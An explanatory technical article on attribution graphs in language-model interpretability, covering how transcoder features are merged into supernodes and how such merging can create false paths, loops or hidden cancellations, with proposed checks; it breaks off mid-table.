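# When Clustered Attribution Graphs Mislead: Causes and Checks

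## What are attribution graphs and supernodes?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe what happens inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. The AI company Anthropic published the method in its current form in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

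A raw attribution graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt, which is far too many to read. Researchers therefore remove the parts that matter least to the output and merge the rest into a few labelled groups called supernodes. The result is a diagram with perhaps six or eight boxes and some arrows, and it looks much like an ordinary explanation. Whether it is a good explanation depends on every step used to produce it, including some judgement calls by the researchers.

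The standard illustration comes from Lindsey and colleagues. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as a person would. Or its training data might have included so much text linking Dallas with Austin that it goes straight to the answer. We can't tell which from the output alone.

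### Features and transcoders

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns these logits into probabilities. Each token position has a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which the model's layers read from and add to. Attention layers move information between positions, which is how information about "Dallas" can reach the final word, "is", where the model predicts the next token. The other layers, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), use many artificial neurons to process information within a single position.

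Neurons would be the obvious things to put in a diagram, but most of them respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model needs to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. Anthropic's method therefore swaps the neurons for something easier to read. A transcoder is a second, separately trained network that imitates an MLP layer: it receives the same input and tries to produce the same output. It differs from the MLP in having many more internal units, of which only a few are active at a time. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write the computation in two lines:

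z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the vector that enters the layer and ŷ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. The function f sets weak values to zero, and the transcoder learns the matrices W and the constants b in training. Each entry of z is a feature. Its row in the encoder matrix W_enc determines which inputs activate it, and its column in the decoder matrix W_dec determines what it adds to the output. Training penalises the transcoder for inaccurate estimates and for using many features at once. There are often at least 32 times as many features as numbers in h.

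Because many units are available but few are in use at once, a feature often corresponds to something a person can name. Researchers choose the name by running a large body of text through the model, looking at the snippets where the feature is most active, and checking which output tokens' scores it raises or lowers. A feature that fires on mentions of Texas is named "Texas", and one late in the model that raises the score of "Austin" is named "say Austin". A person or another language model infers these names from the evidence, and they are not part of the computation itself.

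Anthropic's papers use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. A feature in an ordinary transcoder writes only to the output of its own layer, while a cross-layer feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The estimate for layer ℓ is therefore a sum of contributions from features at layer ℓ and below. This design is meant to avoid duplicate features, which arise because models tend to repeat and amplify information as it passes through the layers, and per-layer transcoders produce a new feature at each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that a graph built from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1.

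The imitation is imperfect. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, even with 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP in a model with transcoder features produces what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. They built one for an 18-layer research model and tested it on prompts that the original got right without being very confident. The two models' most likely next tokens matched on about half of these prompts. That is impressive given that every MLP is an imitation, but it makes the replacement model a poor basis for explaining any particular answer, since small errors in early layers grow in later ones.

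So for each prompt they construct a local replacement model, which is valid for that prompt only. It takes three steps.

1. Swap each MLP for the transcoder features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning how much each position draws from each other position. Record also the normalisation factors, the divisors that rescale the residual stream before a layer reads it. Then hold both fixed at the recorded values.
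3. At every layer and token position, subtract the transcoder's estimate from the true MLP output, and add the difference back in as a constant.

After the third step, the local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output scores exactly, because the correction adds whatever was missing. The agreement is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way, as Ameisen and colleagues say explicitly. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but becomes less accurate away from it.

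The second step also has a drawback. With attention frozen, a graph can show that information about Dallas travelled to the last token, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Freezing is useful because it helps make the interactions between features linear. MLPs, attention and normalisation are all nonlinear, but once each is either replaced by features or held constant, the effect of one feature on another's input is a simple multiplication. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that process images as well as text, relies on the same property and describes the frozen model as locally linear around its input.

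### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph shows the local replacement model's computation on its prompt. It has four types of node. Embedding nodes stand for the prompt's tokens. Each feature node stands for a feature active at one position, so the same feature can appear several times. Error nodes hold the corrections from the third step, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones because nothing in the graph explains them. Output nodes stand for the candidate next tokens. The open-source implementation by Hanna and colleagues includes the ten most likely candidates by default, or fewer if a smaller number already covers 95% of the probability.

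An edge runs from a source node s to a target node t and carries the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the linear weight between the two in the local replacement model. That linear weight adds up all the direct routes from what the source writes to what the target reads, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. Routes that pass through another feature do not count here. They show up in the graph as separate edges, one after the other.

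Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its linear weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5. The edge between them is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If "say Austin" also receives an edge of 1.5 from a "say a capital" feature and one of −0.5 from an error node, and nothing else, its total input is 3. A feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges because everything upstream contributes linearly, through multiplication and addition only. The one remaining nonlinearity is the feature's own threshold. If 3 is above that threshold, the feature becomes active; otherwise it stays at zero and gets no node.

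An edge weight is precise, but it describes the local replacement model rather than the original model. To learn about the original model, researchers have to change feature activations in it and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

### Node influence

Edges show only direct effects, but a node can strongly affect the output without a direct edge to it. For example, the token "Dallas" might affect the output almost entirely through "Texas". To rank nodes, Ameisen and colleagues compute a node influence score that accounts for every path to the output.

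In a toy graph with two features, F and G, the output receives an edge of 6 from F and one of 4 from G. F receives 3 from the token "Dallas" and −1 from an error node, and G receives 2 from the token "capital". To compute influence, we first drop the signs, so −1 becomes 1, and then divide each node's incoming edges by their sum so that they add up to 1. The edges into the output become 0.6 from F and 0.4 from G. Those into F become 0.75 from "Dallas" and 0.25 from the error node, and the edge from "capital" into G becomes 1.0. The strength of a path is the product of the normalized edges along it, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output.

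| Node | Path to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature F | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Feature G | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Token "Dallas" | 0.75 × 0.6, through F | 0.45 |
| Token "capital" | 1.0 × 0.4, through G | 0.4 |
| Error node | 0.25 × 0.6, through F | 0.15 |

The influences of the three nodes with no inputs of their own (the two tokens and the error node) add up to 1, so they can be read as shares: 45% of the output traces back to "Dallas", 40% to "capital" and 15% to something the transcoder failed to capture. The features' scores overlap with these shares, because F lies on the path from "Dallas" to the output. The error node was pushing F down, but its score would also be 0.15 if it had pushed F up by the same amount, because the score measures how much a node matters and ignores the direction.

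Real graphs have far too many paths to list, but a matrix does the job. Let A now be the table of normalised weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the paths of one step, A² (A multiplied by itself) the paths of two steps, and so on. The influence of every node on every other is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can loop. In the toy graph it ends at A². With several output nodes, a node's score is the average of its influences on them, weighted by their probabilities.

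Dropping signs and normalising are done for convenience, and it isn't obvious that the resulting node influence should track anything in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and measuring how much the original model's output changed. Node influence predicted the size of the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

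### Pruning

Pruning uses these scores to shrink the graph. The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, 80% by default in Ameisen and colleagues' version. It then prunes the edges in much the same way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and it removes some of the computation as well as the clutter. The researchers picked the thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping the important paths and getting a graph that a person can work with, and they call the choice arbitrary.

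Pruned graphs are still cluttered, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with per-layer transcoders. Pruning to a threshold of 0.7 left around 585 features per graph. For the Dallas prompt, a severe threshold of 0.4 still left 42.

### Why readers group nodes

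Many of those nodes do nearly the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues' clearest example is an invented acronym. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different capitalisations and contexts. Those differences could matter in another prompt, but here the only relevant fact is that the word starts with a D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Showing them separately would not help explain this answer, so the researchers merge them into one supernode, "Digital".

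Such near-duplicates arise partly because transcoders tend to learn features more specific than the concept a reader has in mind, a problem known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature should be. They found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had narrower features. Describing "the part of the model that says 'during'" therefore requires combining several features.

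There is no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes those with similar effects on the output or similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried automatic clustering but found that no method could produce all the groupings they needed, and they concede that the process is somewhat subjective. In 15 hand-annotated graphs for Gemma-2-2B, Patel and colleagues found that annotators had placed an average of 34 features per graph in between six and seven supernodes, with about five features in each.

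Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features in the pruned graph for the Dallas prompt into supernodes with names such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". One of the features in "Texas" responds to text about law and government in that state. Its legal side plays no particular part in this prompt, so the shared label treats it simply as a Texas feature. An arrow between two supernodes summarises the edges between their members. "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which promotes "say Austin". "Capital" promotes "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". The "Dallas" features also have direct positive connections to the output "Austin" that skip Texas. The graph therefore shows the replacement model reaching "Austin" both through Texas and through a more direct association.

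Studies of other models have found similar results. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a survey by several laboratories, reports the intermediate "Texas" step and the shortcut in Gemma-2-2B. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a hand-made analysis of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that uses raw neurons instead of transcoder features. The groups in that analysis include "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

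### Who makes these graphs

Anthropic has not released its transcoders for Haiku, but its method is public. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released an open-source library, circuit-tracer. According to its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme led the work together with the group Decode Research. The library computes the graph for a prompt, prunes it, displays it and lets the user intervene on features in the model. Users can click on a node in the display to see its strongest inputs and the texts that activate it. They can also pin interesting nodes to a separate panel, and merge and name them there. Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

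People who don't want to write code can do the same on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. By the time of the 2025 survey, its users had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published another implementation, and the company Goodfire has built one for internal use. Training cross-layer transcoders used to be the hard part for outsiders, but it is getting easier. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs. Their software then passes the transcoder to circuit-tracer, which makes the graphs.

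Reading an attribution graph now takes longer than computing one. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. Patel and colleagues use the same one to two hours as the time needed to annotate a graph in full. Beginners can expect to take longer. In the LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a researcher describes printing the activations for the Dallas graph and annotating them by hand over several days. Annotating thousands of graphs this way is impractical, so since late 2025 several groups have used clustering algorithms and language models to form and name supernodes. Patel and colleagues' pipeline costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph.

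## What does merging nodes do to the paths in a graph?

Merging nodes into supernodes can create a path between supernodes that doesn't exist between any of the nodes inside them. A diagram can therefore be wrong even if every edge in the underlying attribution graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes a "not-very-principled abstraction" and say that grouping by hand probably loses information. Their method for computing the arrows between supernodes makes it possible to work out what is lost.

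### From edges to arrows

Ameisen and colleagues give a formula for the arrow from a source group S to a target group T. On the natural reading of its terms, it is

arrow(S→T) = Σ e_t x_t(S) / Σ e_t

where both sums run over the members t of the target group. Here x_t(S) is the share of t's input that comes from all the members of S together, using normalised edge weights like those in the influence calculation. The weight e_t, which the paper calls frac_external, is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside its own group.

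The formula averages over the targets but adds over the sources, so a group with many members tends to have stronger outgoing arrows than a group with few. In the acronym example, "say D_" contains six features and "say _A" only one.

The weight e_t makes sense because members of a group often feed one another. Suppose a group contains two features, b1 and b2. b1 takes all its input from node A, while b2 takes 90% of its input from b1 and 10% from node D. Since most of b2's input comes from b1, its inputs from outside the group should count for little. The weights are 1 for b1 and 0.1 for b2, so the arrow from A to the group is (1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) / 1.1 = 0.91. A plain average would give 0.5, which is far too low, since A supplies all of b1's input directly and 90% of b2's through b1.

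Node influence doesn't depend on the signs of edges, but the arrows in the published diagrams are evidently signed. In Ameisen and colleagues' diagram for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the basketball features have negative edges to the output "football". Signs cause additional problems, so the next few examples use only positive edges.

### A path that isn't there

Now suppose that b1 and b2 do not feed each other, and the graph consists of two separate chains, A → b1 → E → output and D → b2 → C → output. A supplies all of b1's input, and b1 supplies all of E's. In the other chain, D supplies all of b2's input, and b2 supplies all of C's. The output takes half its input from E and half from C.

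For example, b1 could be a feature for Texan law, which responds to the word "statute" and promotes legal terms. b2 could be a feature for Texan cities, which responds to "Dallas" and promotes "say Austin". An annotator could reasonably put both in a box named "Texas".

We'll call that box B. Both members take all their input from outside it, so they have equal weight, and the arrow from A to B is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The arrow from D to B is also 0.5. The arrows from B to C and from B to E are both 1, because C and E each receive all their input from a member of B. Multiplying along the arrows gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 as the share of C's input that traces back to A, but in the original graph that share is zero.

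| Claim | Original graph | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Share of C that traces back to A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of C that traces back to D | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of E that traces back to A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of E that traces back to D | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing "statute" would leave "say Austin" unchanged, even though the merged diagram shows "statute" supplying half of the push towards it. Each arrow is a fair summary on its own, since "statute" does supply half of the group's input and the group does supply all of the input to "say Austin". The mistake comes from multiplying the two, which assumes that the part of the group that "statute" feeds also feeds "say Austin".

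Nodes like b1 and b2 could be merged in practice. Ameisen and colleagues prefer to group features that promote one another, which would keep these two apart, but they don't require it, and some of their groups are quite mixed. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode contains features sensitive to "Michael", a layer-1 feature that already responds to the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that also respond to unrelated things, including one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. These features are unlikely to all have the same inputs. Automated grouping can be even looser. Patel and colleagues' pipeline gives a language model descriptions of the features to group, and they list as a limitation that it ignores the attribution flow between features, so two features described as "Texas" would look like an obvious match.

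### When merging is safe

The condition for safe merging comes from the theory of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a process that jumps between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The normalised edges of an attribution graph define a Markov chain if we read them backwards. The walk starts at the output and jumps to one of its inputs, with a probability equal to that input's share. It repeats this step from each node it reaches until it arrives at a token or an error node, which have no inputs.

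A node's influence is the probability that this walk visits it. In the toy graph from the previous section, the walk goes from the output to F with probability 0.6 and from F to "Dallas" with probability 0.75. It therefore reaches "Dallas" with probability 0.45, which matches the node's influence score.

Merging nodes amounts to recording which box the walk is in, but not which node. That is harmless if every node in a box gives the same odds for where the walk goes next. Otherwise the record leaves out something that affects the next jump, and multiplying arrows gives the wrong answer. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell set out this condition in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960) and call a chain that meets it lumpable. For supernodes, the condition is that **all members of a group must take the same share of their input from every other group**, where a node outside any supernode counts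 as a group of one. This version is derived here from the definitions above and is not a published result about attribution graphs.

The proof is short. Let P be the table of normalised weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Let V be a table with a row for each node and a column for each group, containing a 1 where the node belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. Then PV lists the share of input that each node takes from each group. If the condition holds, nodes in the same group have identical rows in PV, so

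PV = VM

where M is the table of arrows between groups. Multiplying by P again gives P²V = PVM = VM², and repeating this gives PᵏV = VMᵏ for paths of any length k. The left side adds up the paths between individual nodes and the right side adds up the paths in the diagram, so they agree.

The condition applies only to a group's inputs, so its members can feed different later nodes. The three "Digital" features in the acronym example probably come close to meeting it because they all respond to the same word at the same position, but b1 and b2 fail it completely.

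### Measuring how far a group is from the condition

Few real groups will meet the condition exactly, so it is more useful to measure how far they are from meeting it. One way is to compare the share of input that each member of a group takes from every other group. If the members of "Texas" all take between 70% and 80% of their input from "Dallas", merging them distorts paths from "Dallas" very little. If one member takes 95% and another takes nothing, the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" doesn't show how much of what "Texas" passes on came from "Dallas".

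This spread limits the error. The true strength of a path from S through B to C is at least the arrow from B to C multiplied by the smallest share that any member of B takes from S, and at most the same arrow multiplied by the largest share. With shares between 0.7 and 0.8 and an onward arrow of 0.5, the true strength is between 0.35 and 0.4. In the "statute" example, the shares are 0 and 1 and the onward arrow is 1, so the true strength could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The merged diagram shows 0.5, but we can't tell from that whether the path exists. For a longer path, we multiply the smallest shares at every box to get the lower limit and the largest shares to get the upper one.

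When a group's members feed one another, the comparison also requires tracing those internal inputs back to where they entered the group. In the earlier case where b2 echoed b1, b2 takes nothing directly from A but gets 90% of its input from A through b1. The shares to compare are therefore 1 for b1 and 0.9 for b2, so merging them is nearly harmless even though their direct inputs look very different.

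None of this requires running the model again. Hanna and colleagues' library returns the full table of direct effects for a prompt, and the shares can be calculated from it by division. Published evaluations of supernodes measure other things. Ameisen and colleagues don't quantify how coherent their groups are, and leave readers to judge whether they look sensible. Patel and colleagues score theirs by testing whether a language model can use a group's description to pick out one of the group's features, or texts that activate those features. The two Texas features could do well on both tests, since the description "Texas" fits each of them. Passing the spread check means only that the merge has added little error to the paths, so a group that passes can still have a bad label or rest on a faulty graph.

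### Weighting members by influence

Changing the average to give more weight to members with more influence on the output fixes some problems. Suppose we merge F and G, the two features in the toy graph from the previous section. The original formula weights them equally because neither takes input from the other, so the arrows into the merged node become 0.375 from "Dallas", 0.5 from "capital" and 0.125 from the error node. This makes "capital" appear to matter more than "Dallas", when it actually matters less. If we weight F and G by their influences of 0.6 and 0.4, the arrows become 0.45, 0.4 and 0.15, which match the shares in the original graph.

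Influence weights always preserve group totals. The influence a source passes through a group is the sum, over the members, of each member's influence times the share it takes from that source. Dividing this sum by the group's total influence gives the influence-weighted average share, which is the weight on the merged arrow. Multiplying that weight by the group's total influence therefore recovers the original sum.

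Merging nodes can create false paths even when the totals are correct. In the "statute" example, b1 and b2 each have an influence of 0.5, so the new weights are equal and the arrows do not change. The diagram correctly traces half of the output back to A and half to D. But the original graph has two paths to the output, each with a strength of 0.5, while the diagram has four, each with a strength of 0.25. Two of those four do not exist in the original graph, and they account for half of the total path strength.

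Influence weights give the wrong paths here because they reflect a group's total effect on the output, while a path claim is about its effect along one path. They would give the right paths if all later nodes used the members of B in the same proportions, but C uses only b2 and E uses only b1. A diagram with influence weights can therefore support the claim that "Dallas" accounts for 45% of an output, but not, by itself, the claim that "Dallas" acts through "Texas".

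### Members that push in opposite directions

Merging can also hide real effects when some edges are negative. Suppose group B contains b1, which adds 3 to the input of C, and b2, which subtracts 3, while an unrelated node adds 2. If we add up the signed edges from the group, the arrow from B to C is zero, and the unrelated node seems to be the only thing driving C. If we add their absolute values instead, B seems to supply three quarters of C's input (6 out of 8), and the reader can't see that the effects of b1 and b2 cancel. Either way, the merged graph hides C's dependence on the balance between b1 and b2, even though switching off b2 alone would raise C's input from 2 to 5.

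Effects can also cancel on the way into a group, because the formula averages over the targets. Say that A contributes +0.4 of b1's input and −0.4 of b2's, and that b1 contributes +0.4 of C's input and b2 −0.4, with the rest coming from elsewhere. A strengthens b1, which raises C, and weakens b2, which would otherwise have lowered C. Both routes push C up. But the arrow from A to B averages to zero and the arrow from B to C sums to zero, so the diagram doesn't show A's effect on C.

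Arora and colleagues report that features with similar inputs often have opposing effects on the output, and that mixing them weakens the effect of steering the group. They tried three standard clustering algorithms on neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts about state capitals. Between 10% and 23% of the pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on every output counted, depending on the algorithm and the number of clusters. Their own method penalises opposite signs and almost eliminates these pairs.

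On the Dallas prompt, that method produced a separate cluster labeled "not[southern capitals]". Switching it off raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%, whereas switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered it to 52.7%. A single cluster containing both would probably have promoted "Austin" on balance, and the suppression would have been easy to miss. Combining opposing effects can also make the label inaccurate, because Arora and colleagues' system averages the members' effects on the output before a language model describes them, and the opposing effects may largely cancel.

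Ameisen and colleagues prefer groups whose effects have the same sign. This is a sensible safeguard, but the signs need to match for each target separately. A basketball feature and a football feature might both promote "say a sport" but have opposite effects on the outputs "basketball" and "football". A simple test is to divide the absolute value of the sum of a group's edge weights to a target by the sum of their absolute values. The result is 1 if all the weights have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely, as those of b1 and b2 do in the first example of this subsection.

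### Groups that span several layers

Edges in an attribution graph only run forward through the layers, but a group can contain nodes from different layers. If an early node in one group feeds a second group, and the second group feeds a later node in the first, the merged diagram has arrows in both directions between the two groups.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph, built with per-layer transcoders, for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In this graph, a set of Copenhagen features activates a Denmark feature, which starts a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another. Merging all the Copenhagen features into one node and all the Denmark features into another would turn this chain into a loop.

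A simple example shows how merging nodes can distort the paths in a graph. The graph's only path runs from the token "Copenhagen" through an early Copenhagen feature, a Denmark feature and a late Copenhagen feature to the output. Each node supplies all the input to the next. If the two Copenhagen features are merged, the merged node receives an arrow of 0.5 from the token and another of 0.5 from Denmark, because the early feature took all its input from the token and the late feature took all of its input from Denmark. The merged node sends an arrow of 1 to Denmark and another arrow of 1 directly to the output.

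The merged diagram therefore contains a path from the token through the Copenhagen box straight to the output, with a strength of 0.5. Half of the influence seems to bypass Denmark, although none of it does. The real route, which goes round the loop once, has a strength of only 0.25. The remaining 0.25 belongs to routes that go round two or more times, which don't exist in the original graph. This is a serious error for questions like whether a model reaches "Austin" through Texas or skips it, because merging across layers can by itself create a shortcut.

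The risk is greatest with per-layer transcoders, which produce longer chains. For a capital-city analogy of this kind, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length of 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer version. Patel and colleagues use per-layer transcoders, and their pipeline ignores the layer and token position of each feature and does nothing to prevent loops. When they let it sort every feature in the graph, its groups averaged 26 members, more than five times the average for human annotators.

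Loops are easy to find because a program can check whether any sequence of arrows leads back to the box where it started. Splitting the group where paths leave and re-enter it, for example into "early Copenhagen" and "late Copenhagen", removes the loop. Restricting every group to a single layer would prevent all loops, but it would also bring back many of the near-duplicates that made grouping necessary. It makes more sense to split only the groups that cause a loop, then check the spread of input shares in the groups that remain.

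## Why do different ways of grouping features give different answers?

A transcoder doesn't record which features belong together, so whoever draws the diagram has to decide. This is hard mainly because features are often narrower than the concept a reader wants to see. People and programs compensate for this in different ways, so they can produce very different diagrams of the same graph.

### Features that are too narrow

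In the "during" test from the first section, feature splitting left no single feature active on all twelve prompts. Ameisen and colleagues think each of the narrower features may still represent something sensible, such as one kind of context that calls for "during". One feature might cover historical periods ("during the war") and another scheduled events ("during the meeting"). The test was small, with twelve prompts for one word, but the researchers also noticed multiple "say X" features for other words.

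In feature absorption, a related problem that is harder to spot, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one, and the general feature stops responding to them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. The training penalty on using many features at once probably encourages this. If a "New York" feature already writes everything that a "US city" feature would add, activating both increases the penalty with no benefit. The "US city" feature would then appear in the graph for a prompt about Chicago but not for the same prompt about New York. A reader comparing the two graphs could conclude that the model handles the cities differently, when the difference is in the transcoder.

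A smaller transcoder would have broader features but capture less of the model's computation. No single size would suit every question, since a reader may care about Texas in one case and US states in another. Ameisen and colleagues think the answer is probably a hierarchical transcoder, with broad and narrow features side by side, and they point to early attempts to build one. For now, researchers group features into supernodes instead. This makes prompts awkward to compare, because different features in a category are active on different prompts, so boxes named "Texas" in two diagrams may have no features in common.

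### Grouping by hand

Ameisen and colleagues want to choose the grouping property to suit each claim, and Haiku's completion of "calc: 36+59=" shows why. Some of the features active on 36 represent its last digit, some its exact value and some its rough size. If we group features by the token they respond to, all of these go into one group, "36". If we group them by what they feed, the last-digit and rough-size features go into different groups, because the former lead to features for a sum ending in 5 and the latter to features for a sum of around 92.

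A single box can show that the answer depends on 36, but we need several to show that the model works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum in parallel. Suppressing the last-digit features also weakened the rest of the last-digit path but left the approximate-size path mostly intact, so the finer grouping seems to reflect a real division in the model.

The researchers tried to cluster features automatically using the features' decoder vectors (what each feature writes) and the graph's adjacency matrix (its table of edges), but these attempts fell short. They don't publish scores, so we can't tell how close they came, but it isn't surprising that a fixed measure would struggle when the relevant property changes from prompt to prompt. The researchers keep polysemantic features, which respond to several unrelated things, as long as the features share a facet that matters on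 the prompt. For example, their "Michael Jordan" group includes a "synergy" feature. That is reasonable for a prompt that has nothing to do with synergy, but a program that judged the feature by its behaviour on all text would probably leave it out.

The annotator should prefer to group features that promote one another and have effects of the same sign, but this only loosely limits which groups they can choose. Two features in the same layer can't promote each other.

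Grouping features by hand leaves room for circular reasoning. Suppose the output "Austin" receives 40% of its input from a feature that clearly stands for Texas, 20% from one that clearly stands for Dallas, and 40% from one that responds to several Texan cities, including Dallas. An annotator who believes that the model reaches "Austin" through Texas may put the third feature in the "Texas" box. That box then supplies 80% of the input, and the direct route from Dallas looks minor. An annotator who believes in the direct route could put the same feature in the "Dallas" box, which would then supply 60%. The two diagrams would show different main routes even though the underlying edges are the same.

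Hand grouping is only partly circular, because the edges are fixed before anyone groups the features. If none of the features promotes "Austin", no grouping can make them appear to, and an experiment on the original model can still contradict the diagram. But if someone chose the groups to illustrate a claim, the diagram adds little evidence for that claim. In a case like the one above, it makes sense to draw the diagram both ways and keep only the conclusions that hold in both.

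The addition example is also unusually easy to check, because the researchers could plot each feature's response to every two-digit sum and see exactly what it does. They suspect that when they study ordinary language, they use broad names such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request" to group features that have distinct roles at different depths.

### Grouping by inputs and outputs

Arora and colleagues' system, ADAG, replaces the annotator's judgement with a fixed measure of similarity. It groups neurons that are influenced by the same words in the prompt and push the model towards the same answers. The published experiments use neurons, but the six-step method would also work for transcoder features.

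1. For each prompt in a set of related ones, such as questions about the capitals of different states, find the neurons that contribute most to the model's five likeliest next tokens.
2. For each of these neurons, calculate how much of its activation comes from each token in the prompt (its input profile) and how much it adds to the logit of each likely next token (its output profile).
3. Compare the input profiles of every two neurons using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. Do the same for the output profiles.
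4. Replace any negative similarity with zero, then combine the two similarities by taking their harmonic mean.
5. Average the result over all the prompts on which both neurons passed step 1. A pair that never passes on the same prompt gets a similarity of zero.
6. Sort the neurons into a chosen number of groups, k, using spectral clustering.

In step 2, the entries in the profiles are

input from token i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

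output to candidate j = m · ∂y_j/∂m

where m is the neuron's activation, x_i is the vector for token i and y_j is the logit of candidate j. The derivatives follow the effect through every neuron in between, so the profiles cover the whole distance from the prompt to the neuron and from the neuron to the answer.

Arora and colleagues argue that the usual evidence about a neuron is too local, because it consists of the text around the neuron's strongest activations and the tokens it directly promotes. They tested this on 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

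The harmonic mean of two similarities a and c is 2ac / (a + c), which is low if either of them is low. If two neurons have very similar inputs (0.9) but almost unrelated outputs (0.1), their ordinary average is 0.5, which looks like a moderate match, but their harmonic mean is only 0.18. If their outputs are opposed, ADAG sets the negative similarity to zero, which makes the harmonic mean zero and keeps neurons with opposite effects apart.

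Spectral clustering treats the neurons as a network in which the similarities are the strengths of the links. It looks for a way to cut the network into k pieces that breaks as little similarity as possible. The version in ADAG first computes a matrix called the normalised Laplacian,

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal table of each neuron's total similarity to all the others. The k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron a set of coordinates, and a standard algorithm called k-means then assigns nearby neurons to the same group. Dividing by the totals in D discourages the algorithm from cutting off a few stray neurons and leaving all the others in one lump.

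The researchers choose the number of groups, k, by hand. They used 64 groups for the state capitals and 20 for a set of prompts about medication. Since the 64 groups cover every state in the dataset, the diagram for the Dallas question also contains groups with labels such as "Hawaii Hilo". Switching off the "Hawaii Hilo" group left the probability of "Austin" unchanged at 96.5%.

### Three measures of a good grouping

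Arora and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear in advance what makes a good supernode. They choose three properties and measure each on the state capitals.

Size imbalance is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their average. It is 0 if all groups are the same size. The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. For one neuron, it is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the neuron's average distance to the other members of its own group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the neuron is much closer to its own group than to any other, 0 means that it is equally close to its own group and the nearest other one, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group. The third measure is the share of neuron pairs within a group that have opposite effects on every output counted.

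The table compares several methods at 16 and 64 groups. The first four use spectral clustering on the combined similarities. The last three work directly on each neuron's profiles, joined into one long list.

| Method | Size imbalance (16 / 64) | Silhouette (16 / 64) | Opposite-sign pairs (16 / 64) |
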